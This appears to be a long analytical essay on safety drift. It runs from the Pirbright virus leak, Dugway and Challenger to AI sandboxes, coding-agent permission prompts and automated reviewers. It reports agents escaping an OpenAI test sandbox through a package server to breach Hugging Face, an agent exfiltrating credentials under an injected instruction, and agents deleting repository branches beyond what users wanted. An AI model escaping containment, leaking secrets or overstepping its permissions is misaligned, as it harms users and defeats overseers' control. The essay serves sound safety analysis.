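Defra licensed both organizations to handle the virus, inspected them and was a major customer of both. According to Spratt's group, Defra provided about 65 percent of the funding for IAH's work at Pirbright. In Anderson's budget figures for 2007–08, Defra's share was 43 percent, still the largest from any single source.

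The Defra official who regulated the site told Anderson that he had worried about its physical condition. He also knew that Merial was producing large volumes of virus and that live virus was probably getting into the drains, but he was confident that the final treatment plant would kill it before it reached the public sewer. He may have been right, but the plant could not stop virus from leaking out of the drains on the way there. He had also noticed that IAH and Merial communicated poorly and had held joint meetings to improve this, but nobody formally assessed how much risk the poor communication added.

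Inspections were unlikely to correct the mistake. Inspectors usually came once a year and did not test any of the equipment. Defra inspected IAH in December 2006 and found it satisfactory overall. At Merial, Defra and the government's veterinary medicines agency divided the inspections between them but did not exchange reports, so neither could be sure that the other had covered what it left out.

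Anderson found that people at Defra knew of the risks but had accepted them as a "tacit risk" and never formally escalated them. Senior managers told him they had not known about the weaknesses at Pirbright. Helen Ghosh, the department's top civil servant, said such discussions would not have reached the management board because it trusted local processes. Anderson blamed the regulatory system and thought the official had done his best with limited resources.

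Callaghan was more critical of the department's position. He concluded that an independent regulator with the right technical knowledge who read Merial's letters about the state of the drains would at least have sought confirmation that they were working, and would have considered enforcement. He was judging with hindsight, but Defra could easily have requested a survey of the pipes at any time after 2003. A bad result might have forced it to halt research and vaccine production that it needed, and a regulator in that position has a reason not to request a survey, even if nobody consciously acts on it.

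### How far Pirbright fits Vaughan's account

Pirbright is a case of accepted deviance in the sense that the laboratory departed from its own containment standard for years, and people who knew the pipes were suspect let the work continue. Anderson, drawing on the earlier reviews, described "a creeping degradation of standards" and lowered expectations.

NASA accepted risks through formal reviews and waivers, but at Pirbright there seems to have been no meeting at which anyone decided that a leaking pipe was tolerable. The organizations repeatedly agreed that the pipes needed replacing but did not replace them. This left much less of a record, because postponing a repair doesn't require anyone to sign a document accepting the risk.

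No one at Pirbright knew for certain that the pipes leaked. They knew that the pipes were old and doubtful, and they had not inspected them thoroughly enough to learn more. The leak itself was therefore closer to a latent error, which persisted because people tolerated the doubt about the pipes. NASA's engineers could take apart a recovered booster and measure the damage, but Pirbright's staff had no such evidence about a buried drain. Spratt thought that virus had probably been leaking for months, and perhaps years, before 2007 without infecting any farm. The last farm outbreak blamed on the site had been in 1960, and his group suspected that the long quiet period had led to some complacency.

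A simpler explanation is that the site was short of money. The safety officer's four years of letters support this, since he clearly had not come to regard the pipes as normal. But lack of money does not explain why nobody ordered a thorough inspection, which would have cost far less than new pipes, or why neither safety officer knew what the other knew. The organizations seem to have come to accept the defect as normal, even though at least one person inside them had not.

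Later events also suggest that money was not the whole explanation. Defra made repairs to the drains a condition of Merial's return to work, and the company got its licence back on November 6, 2007. Thirteen days later, a faulty valve at Merial released live virus into the drains again. The drains had been improved over three months of work, and they contained it. The licence had also required IAH and Merial to agree on how they would share information, but they had not done so, and IAH told Anderson it had not known that Merial had resumed production.

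Callaghan recommended moving inspection and enforcement from Defra to HSE. HSE later prosecuted the laboratory, by then renamed the Pirbright Institute, for licence breaches that had released no virus. The institute had reported the breaches itself, pleaded guilty and paid a £22,000 fine. Because a breach was an offence even when nothing escaped, the laboratory could not excuse it by saying that no harm had been done.

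### Dugway and the samples that were not dead

Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, supplied other laboratories with anthrax samples for research and for testing detection equipment. Its staff had treated the samples to kill the bacteria, and the recipients handled them as harmless. In May 2015, a company in Maryland found live anthrax in one of the samples it had received.

The Defense Department's review that July found that over about 12 years, Dugway had sent live samples to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries. Later tracing raised the count. The samples contained few live spores, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. But when officials tested the treated batches that Dugway still had in stock, more than half contained live spores.

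Dugway did check its samples before shipping them, but each check covered only a small part of a batch and could easily miss a few survivors elsewhere in it. The review described several problems rather than a single cause: thin scientific evidence about how reliably the treatment worked, no common standard for the treatment or the check, and military laboratories that each followed their own procedures. When a sample passed, the result seemed to confirm that the treatment worked, though the check was too weak to show this. The recipients had no reason to check again because Dugway had certified the samples as dead.

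Anyone who read the correspondence at Pirbright would have found the defect. Fixing it required money and a person with the authority to stop work until the pipes were sound. Dugway's files contained a long series of passed checks, so somebody there needed to assume that the treatment had failed and try hard to prove it. An engineer should do the same with a test environment that everyone believes is offline.

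### Where the comparison with AI holds

Like Pirbright's drain, OpenAI's package server was a shared service that people could easily regard as routine infrastructure. Both barriers also had to contain more than before. Merial's output outgrew the drains, and an AI company that keeps the same sandbox for each new model relies on it to contain a more capable system every time.

People can also tolerate weaknesses in one layer of containment because they trust another. Merial's disinfection did not have to be complete because a final treatment plant stood at the end of the pipe, and the regulator worried less about live virus in the pipe because he trusted that plant. AI laboratories rely on the sandbox in the same way when they switch off a model's filters for a test. Such decisions may be sensible if the other layer works, but somebody has to check that it does, and at Pirbright nobody was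 responsible for checking across the whole site.

The comparison with AI is limited because a virus does not search for gaps in its containment, as an agent may. The virus at Pirbright probably needed a leak, a wet July, passing lorries and cattle in the right field to escape, and these may have taken years to coincide. An agent trying to finish a task may test every route it can reach, and two hundred copies can do so in one evening. A known hole that goes a decade without causing an escape from a biological laboratory could therefore let a capable agent out on the first night.

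The virus also stayed much the same from year to year, so regulators could assign it a containment level and keep it there. A new AI model may behave differently from its predecessor, so a containment level that suited last year's model has to be justified again.

In other respects, AI engineers have the easier job. They can try a forbidden network route in seconds, as often as they like, whereas the surveyors at Pirbright had to inspect buried pipes. With good logs, engineers can also tell which run sent which request, while Spratt's group had two nearly identical viruses and could not say whose had escaped. But somebody has to run the tests and keep the logs. Pirbright's managers could have had their pipes surveyed earlier, but did not do so until after the outbreak.

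## Models of drift and why a clean record proves little

Vaughan's cycle fits the Pirbright case only loosely, because nobody there formally accepted the old pipes. Three other models of drift fit it better, because in them a safety standard can erode without anyone reviewing the departure from it or even noticing it.

To compare the models, suppose the payroll test's sandbox has a list of 40 network destinations that the agents may contact, such as the package mirror and a few documentation sites, and a firewall that blocks everything else. Engineers add entries as they need them, and two years later the list has 86. Vaughan's model would apply if reviewers knowingly approved entries that broke a written rule and used each approval to justify the next, but a list can double without any such review.

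### Cost, effort and the boundary of safe operation

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) models an organization as working within three boundaries, beyond which it goes out of business, overloads its staff, or risks an accident. Managers push work away from the business boundary by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do things. People also vary how they do a job from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. The two pressures turn this random variation into a steady migration toward the accident boundary.

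In the payroll test, an engineer can open a route to a public site in a minute, but adding a missing package to the mirror takes a morning. The manager sees idle computers and prefers the quick fix. Deleting the entry afterwards saves no work and may break a colleague's test. Nearly every incentive therefore favors a longer list, even though nobody wants one.

Backup defences make this migration harder to see. Rasmussen expected them to decay under cost pressure, because a breach of one has no visible effect while the others hold. How far one person can safely go then depends on what others have already done. He found this pattern in the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where people in different parts of the shipping business had each tried to save time or money and none could see how their decisions combined. In the payroll test, one engineer might permit a site that accepts uploads because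 the sandbox holds nothing worth stealing, while another puts a real password into the sandbox because the network list is short. Each decision makes sense only if the other engineer has not made theirs.

NASA's engineers examined the damaged seals and argued about them, but in Rasmussen's model there may be no one who examines the combined state of the defences, and so no one who decides to accept it. Rasmussen also saw limited value in finding the one error that set off an accident, because he thought that without it, another error would very likely have caused the accident later.

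### When the written rule moves too

In 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, attributes the shootdown partly to practical drift, which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". A local shortcut works, people repeat it, and repetition makes it look legitimate.

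Suppose the payroll team's written procedure requires an owner and an expiry date for every destination on the list. The form accepts a blank expiry date, so busy engineers leave it blank, and new staff learn to fill in the form from colleagues instead of from the procedure. This may cause the team no trouble, because its members know what is on the list. It becomes dangerous when another team reads the procedure, concludes that old entries expire automatically, and runs a riskier test in the same sandbox.

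An accident may interrupt such drift without ending it. Baron, an aviation safety consultant, describes an airline whose staff did not use its written procedures for handing work from one shift to the next. After an accident, the airline immediately tried to return to the procedures. Baron expects organizations to drift again over time, even after serious accidents.

In practical drift the written procedure stays where it was, so an auditor who reads it and then watches people work can find the gap. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, studied a case in which the procedure moved as well. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, follows the maintenance history behind Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a mechanism in its tail snapped. A nut travelling along a screw moved the horizontal tail, and without enough grease the nut's thread wore away. In the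 mid-1960s, the manufacturer had recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval then grew in steps:

| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Increase on previous step | Multiple of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300 | – | 1.0 |
| 1985 | 700 | 133% | 2.3 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 33% | 5.3 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 59% | 8.5 |

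Some of these steps required no decision about the screw. In 1987, for example, mechanics greased the screw at every second inspection of a certain type, and the greasing interval grew because those inspections moved further apart. The interval for a separate check of thread wear grew from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550. According to Dekker, nobody broke a rule, and the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear check.

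Incident reports would not have revealed the problem either. Before 1985, a wear check that came thousands of hours late might have counted as an incident, but by 1996 the schedule allowed the same delay. Mechanics often greased the screw at night, through openings barely large enough for one hand, but they did not report this because the job was always like that.

*Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) lists five features of drift: competition for scarce resources, small steps, sensitivity to starting conditions, technology that is hard to control, and the contribution of the committees and regulators meant to prevent accidents. Dekker treats normalization of deviance as one part of this wider process. He also argues that managers can easily measure the time or money a change saves, but not how much safety they gave up to get it.

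A sandbox list could drift in this way if the written standard were "the current approved list". An auditor would then find that the firewall matched the standard both at 40 entries and at 86. The review committee might make matters worse, because engineers would trust an approved entry more than a colleague's quick fix and have less reason to question it later. An entry can also become more permissive without anyone editing it, for example when a code-hosting site adds a feature that runs programs.

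### What 24 safe flights could prove

In all these models, people take some comfort because nothing has gone wrong yet. We can partly calculate how much comfort a clean record justifies.

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. Suppose that every flight had the same chance p of ending in disaster and that no flight affected another. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was then (1 − p)²⁴. The usual way to find the highest risk that is still compatible with such a record is to ask which p would have produced it only 5 percent of the time:

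(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 11.7 percent per flight. From the flight record alone, nobody could rule out an average of one disaster every nine flights. The true risk may have been much lower, but even a shuttle with a 4 percent risk of disaster per flight would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing 24 flights safely.

For any reasonably large number of trials, n, p is about 3/n. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 24 flights the approximation gives 12.5 percent, which is slightly too high. For 1,000 trials it gives 0.3 percent, with negligible error.

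An AI company can run a thousand tests far more cheaply than NASA could fly a thousand shuttle missions. But two hundred copies of one test, started the same evening in the same sandbox, are not independent trials. If one copy never tries a particular route, the others may not either, and the effective sample size could be closer to one.

The formula also assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction d, the chance of a noticed failure in any one run is p × d, and a record with no noticed failures limits only that product. So pd is at most about 3/n, and p is at most about 3/(nd). With 1,000 runs, no noticed failures and d = 0.1, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 percent to 3 percent. At that rate, there would be about 30 failures in the thousand runs and roughly a 5 percent chance that nobody noticed any of them.

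Dugway's checks, which covered only a small part of each anthrax batch, had this weakness. In a sandbox, engineers can estimate d by making some forbidden connections themselves and counting how many set off an alarm. If they make 20 and the monitor catches two, d is about 0.1. The estimate holds only for the kinds of failure they thought to try, and d may be lower for an agent that finds a route nobody expected. If d is zero, even a long series of quiet runs gives no upper bound on the risk.

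### Small steps and shared parts

The payroll list grew from 40 entries to 86 in two years, or about 10 percent a quarter. Over eight quarters, that rate multiplies the list by 1.1⁸, or about 2.14. The first quarter adds four entries and the last about eight. Under baseline shift, a reviewer compares each version with the one before and sees a rise of 10 percent every time, but the list has grown by 114 percent from the original. At the same rate, it would have about 184 entries after four years. The Alaska greasing interval grew more slowly, by about 12 percent a year between 1985 and 1996, but still became more than three and a half times as long.

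The number of entries is only a rough measure of risk. Forty sites that only serve documentation may matter less than one service that fetches pages from anywhere on request, like the package server through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet. The same 10 percent could be harmless in one quarter and serious in the next, so a reviewer has to look at what the new entries give access to.

A team might accept a longer list because it has other defences. Suppose the sandbox has three barriers, each of which fails once in 100 escape attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that all three depend on one component, such as a login system that controls their settings, and that this component fails once in 1,000 attempts and disables them all. The chance of escape rises to about 0.001 + 0.000001, roughly a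 thousand times higher. Making each barrier ten times more reliable would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from the login system.

Dekker describes the same mistake in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks, rating agencies and regulators relied on a formula that used a single constant to represent how strongly mortgages tended to default together. When house prices stopped rising, many mortgages defaulted at once, and Dekker quotes a saying that in a crisis "all correlations go to 1". Barriers in a sandbox can also fail together because they share people as well as components, for example if the same tired engineer maintains all three.

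Drift can do comparable damage even when the barriers share no component. If each of the three barriers weakens until it fails once in 10 attempts, all three fail together once in 1,000, again a thousand times more often than before. Each team would see only its own barrier failing ten times more often, which fits Rasmussen's point that nobody sees how the decisions combine.

### A record earned with a weaker model

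All these calculations assume that the risk stays the same from one trial to the next, but a new AI model changes the risk even if nobody changes the sandbox. Suppose an escape takes four steps and the old model gets each step right one time in ten. If the steps are independent, it escapes once in 10,000 runs on average, and a thousand runs have about a 90 percent chance of passing without an escape. A new model that gets each step right eight times in ten would escape in about 41 percent of runs, or about 82 of the two hundred copies that an engineer starts before going home.

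These numbers are invented, and a real model might never attempt the first step. The old record is still useful evidence about faults that do not depend on the model's skill, such as a firewall that crashes under load. But for escapes that take skill, the count of clean runs must restart at zero with the new model. After 24 clean runs, the upper bound is again 11.7 percent, no matter how many thousands of runs its predecessor completed. NASA made a similar mistake when it relied on flights in warmer weather to justify its coldest launch.

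### Hindsight and testability

The arithmetic would hold even if the theories of drift were wrong, and those theories have serious problems. Dekker himself writes that a slide into disaster is "easy to see and depict in retrospect". Someone who knows which part of an aircraft failed can search decades of records for every decision that affected it and arrange them in sequence. Judging whether that sequence means anything also requires knowing how many other maintenance intervals were lengthened in the same years without harm, and accident investigators have little reason to collect that information.

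A polemical blog post, *fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, accuses a study of the 2010 Pike River coal mine disaster of accepting Dekker's theory in advance and then making the event fit it. The drift explanation of Flight 261 is open to a similar doubt. The recovered screw showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled interval, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. The missed greasing looks like a plain maintenance error. Drift still made the error more dangerous, because one missed greasing on a 1,000-hour schedule would have left the screw without fresh grease for only about 2,000 hours.

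It is also unclear what evidence would count against the theory. *Drifting into failure* (2014), a later article by Dekker and Shawn Pruchnicki, discusses the idea that risk grows gradually, "essentially unrecognised", before an accident. If nobody can recognize the risk at the time, a safe organization and a drifting one look the same until something goes wrong. A single accident can also fit several theories. Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* attributes the Black Hawk shootdown to inadequate control over safety at every level of the organization, using a model quite different from Snook's.

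Rasmussen's version is easier to test because it identifies the pressures that cause the movement. If he was right, the payroll list should grow faster before deadlines, and more slowly once adding a package to the mirror becomes easy. If engineers removed entries as readily as they added them, even under pressure, that would be evidence against his model. Barkett and colleagues have proposed a test to distinguish drift from learning, but researchers have rarely tested such predictions in real organizations.

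*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation that reproduces the drift Rasmussen described. Because the simulation is built on his assumptions, it can show that they lead to drift, but not that real companies behave that way. *Migration toward the boundary* adapts his model to French mountain guides and draws on 17 interviews. Interviews can reveal the pressures guides feel, but not how often giving in to them leads to an accident.

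### What a review of 33 studies found

The research on normalization of deviance has similar gaps. For *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (2023), Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues searched four academic databases in February 2021 for papers on the idea in dangerous industries. They found 147 and kept 33, leaving out those that dealt only with the space shuttle. Of the 33, fourteen concerned healthcare and nine concerned energy, chemicals and similar industries. The rest covered fields such as rail, aviation and firefighting.

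One member of Sedlar's team coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped them into seven components. Four describe the organization: production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, and culture. The other three are a fading sense of risk, a lack of negative consequences, and the organization's response to early warnings. The team arranged the components in a cycle in which each uneventful deviation makes the risk seem smaller, until an accident or an outside intervention breaks the cycle.

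Whether there have been negative consequences depends on what people count. All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster returned, but according to the review, engineers had found erosion on the primary O-rings after 14 of them.

Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but only three of those papers discussed a fading sense of risk, compared with eight of the nine on energy and process industries. The difference may reflect what the researchers chose to write about, or hospital staff may more often depart from a procedure while fully aware of the danger. The review cites clinicians who said they did so to spare patients discomfort or to avoid steps they thought unnecessary.

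Several of the papers warn that people can drop old precautions when a new safety measure is added, because they treat the new measure as a solution instead of a backup. Engineers at an AI company might therefore become less careful about the network list after the company adds a better monitor. Frequent warnings can also lose their effect. On some railway journeys, drivers pass caution signals the whole way and have learned to give them little weight.

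The evidence behind these findings is thin. Sedlar and colleagues found that 21 of the 33 studies relied on secondary data, and many were purely conceptual. They did not formally assess the studies' quality, and they call their own framework preliminary and untested. Because they searched for papers that already used the idea, their review can show how researchers apply it but not how common drift is or how often it ends in harm.

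Harm from shortcuts may be rare. The review cites a paper by Bogard and colleagues on the oil and gas industry, which states that shortcuts seldom lead to serious safety problems and often help a company meet its targets. Rasmussen observed that people almost never follow rules exactly, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. He thought that even in nuclear power stations, operators' departures from procedure were often rational given their workload.

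The payroll list may have grown for equally good reasons. If the original 40 destinations were too few for the agents to do the work, adding to them corrected a mistake. Rasmussen suggested that working close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping a wide margin that people gradually use up. By that reasoning, 86 destinations that someone has recently checked one by one could be safer than 40 that nobody has checked since the first day.

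## How users of coding agents stopped checking permission requests

A whole team maintained the payroll list, but a developer who runs a coding agent on her own laptop usually sets its limits alone. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, writes software by reading and editing files and running commands. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code's default at the time was to read files and run a few harmless commands freely. It stopped and showed the user a permission prompt before it changed a file, ran almost any other command or used the network. Such a prompt contains the agent only if the user reads it and is willing to refuse.

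### One developer's settings over six weeks

Suppose a developer named Dana uses a coding agent to repair the payroll program. On the first day it sends her sixty requests, and she reads them all. Then she starts changing the settings:

| Week | Dana's change | What the agent can now do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Read files and run a few harmless commands |
| 2 | Clicks "don't ask again" for the test command | Run the program's tests |
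| 3 | Writes a rule that allows any Python command | Anything a Python program can do on her laptop |
| 5 | Turns off all prompts for one overnight job | Anything Dana's own account can do |
| 6 | Leaves the prompts off | The same, in every session |

Dana has a sensible reason each time. The Python rule is a large step, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a website. Baseline shift makes it look small to Dana, who was already approving every Python command without reading it. When the overnight job ends without trouble, she takes that as a reason to leave the prompts off.

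Many real users have similar settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Between about half and nearly all of these users had a rule as broad as Dana's, depending on how one reads the company's percentages. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off.

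### Rehberger's warning and Willison's admission

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He was concerned partly with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In passages that Willison (2025) quotes, Rehberger observes that vendors increasingly let the output of language models trigger consequential actions, even though the models do not follow instructions reliably. He argues that "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Usually nothing bad happens, so companies become less careful or drop human oversight.

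Vendors do warn their users. OpenAI named one Codex option "dangerously bypass approvals and sandbox", but it also lets users type "yolo" instead.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, asked in response whether anyone would care before prompt injection caused serious economic harm. In *2025*, his review of the year, he wrote that it "makes total sense" for agents to ask permission by default, since an agent could wipe a home folder or leak passwords. But he found that an agent felt like a completely different product without permission requests, and he runs his own that way all the time. He wrote, "It hasn't burned me yet", and called this the problem.

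In 2025, most coding agents still asked for permission before almost every action. Claude Code for the web and Codex Cloud could run without prompts by default, but they ran on the vendors' machines, where they could not damage a user's personal computer. On laptops, users did most of the loosening themselves, so the charge that vendors ship permissive defaults was only partly right.

Vaughan's theory also fits users less well than it fits NASA. Dana has no review board or written standard. When she approves a command without reading it, she is showing what psychologists call habituation. She no longer notices what she is approving, so she is not accepting a known risk. Her Python rule and her decision to leave the prompts off are closer to accepted deviance, and Willison's case is closer still because he knows the danger well.

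### How closely users check

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August the company gave a figure of 97 percent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they pay more attention to plans, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes one product, the coding agent Devin, that already asks users to approve its plan and then the finished code.

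Surveys provide more direct evidence of inattention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their diligence, so respondents probably paid less attention than they reported.

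Developers who check an agent's code do not necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users may be more likely both to know of such problems and to approve actions this way, but the result gives little reason to expect that more warnings would restore attention.

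In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people over seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8 percent in their later ones. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. But the agents' code may have improved, which would also give careful reviewers less to comment on, and the team had no direct measure of code quality.

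Anthropic tested how attentive people are to permission prompts. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not risking their own files, so developers at work might do better. The low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, unless paid testers also tire faster.

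Users who approve fewer actions by hand do not always supervise less. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often. They let it work and stepped in when it went wrong. This helps only if they notice the problem before the agent does something an interruption can't undo, such as deleting a file.

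### Damage that users approved or never saw

In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to agents taking more initiative than their users wanted, not to attackers.

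*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, they had approved a prompt that gave too little information, and a few reports involved both. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorizes whatever the script contains. People rarely report uneventful sessions, so these counts do not show how often skipping prompts leads to problems.

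A permission prompt can fail even when it contains the information the user needs. *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a blog post by the software company Develeap, retells one user's story of approving a cleanup command that erased their home directory. The command ended with the symbol for that directory. The story rests on the user's own account, but it shows how a few characters can determine whether a command is safe.

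### Sandboxes and automated reviewers as replacements

Vendors argue that removing most permission prompts need not make an agent less safe if people do not read them. One replacement is a sandbox in which the agent can work freely. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use, though this figure does not measure harm. The argument for safety depends on the sandbox restricting access to both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

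Users also need to know what a sandbox covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the agent's file-editing tools or the external services connected to it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82 percent of respondents were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. That is reasonable if the environment is as isolated as they think, but Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

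Limits of this kind can stop harm that neither a person nor an automated reviewer would notice. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the colleague's credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a reviewer checking the agent's actions against the user's wishes would have seen nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would have worked.

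Rules that users write in advance are another possible replacement for permission prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with prompts and automated review in a study of people without professional software backgrounds. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants mostly chose "ask" as their rule, which brought the prompts back, and then approved most of the overreaching actions.

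In March 2026, Anthropic launched an auto mode for Claude Code in which a second AI model makes most of the risky decisions. The agent can read files and edit the project without review. The second model judges most other actions. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

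Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. A quick first check missed 6.6 percent of them and blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. Anthropic added a slower second check, accepting a rise in misses to 17 percent in return for a drop in false blocks to 0.4 percent, and it published both figures. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample also leaves out cases that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later.

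The testers let through 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands in their experiment. Auto mode let through 11 percent of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. But auto mode is also meant to let agents work unattended for hours, which gives them more chances to do harm. An agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions as one supervised by the testers before more of them got through.

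Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on recent Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If repeating a scenario adds little information, the effective number of trials is closer to 72, and the arithmetic used for the shuttle flights gives an upper bound of about 4 percent on the success rate. The attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time with permission prompts and auto mode both off, so the results don't show that auto mode made much difference. The attackers had tuned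 their attacks against an older model, and someone who adapts them to a current model may succeed more often.

### A better control or an abandoned one

Auto mode would be stricter than the setup Dana has by week six, because it ignores rules as broad as her Python rule and checks actions that nobody was checking. In week one, though, it would have replaced her own careful reading with an automated check that sometimes misses things. Anthropic acknowledged this in March, calling auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip prompts but "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

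In its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic recommended using the feature in isolated environments. In August the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, but still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In October it announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

By August, Anthropic was asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Many people do use prompts that way, but prompts were meant to meet a higher standard. This change of standard could reflect either learning or baseline shift. Anthropic's engineers wrote in May that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access was now routine. They said that better safeguards had made failures less likely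 but that the possible damage kept growing. Unlike NASA's managers in 1985, Anthropic ran new tests before it loosened the default, though most of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which sells the product.

It would help to know how users worked before they switched to auto mode. If most had been skipping permission prompts, the new default adds a check, but if many had been reading them, it removes a better one. Measuring serious harm per completed task would also help, because it would include the extra risks an agent takes when it works longer. Independent researchers could also plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in real work and repeat the test with each new model.

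The number of blocked actions is weaker evidence. At Gusto, a payroll software company, auto mode blocked something in about 10 percent of sessions, which Anthropic presents as a sign that it is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10).

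Anthropic's engineers describe auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox. If developers stop using sandboxes once they have an automated reviewer, they will replace a firm limit on what the agent can reach with a check that sometimes fails.

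## Warnings and decisions before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox through a package server and broke into Hugging Face's systems. By then, agents had been misusing the server for nearly twelve weeks, and OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble at least three times. Most of what outsiders know about those warnings comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

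### The test environment and its standing exceptions

OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, an isolated space in which an agent could use a command line and run Python programs. Some runs also let the agent browse the web or install packages. OpenAI set the network rules separately and intended them to block unauthorized traffic and let staff see which model had sent what. The package server ran Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog.

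Several standing exceptions worked against those aims. OpenAI meant to keep the runs separate, but many of them shared the same package server, Artifactory. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) point out in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity apart, so one agent could see what another was fetching. Many runs also logged in with the same credential, which made it harder for staff to tell them apart.

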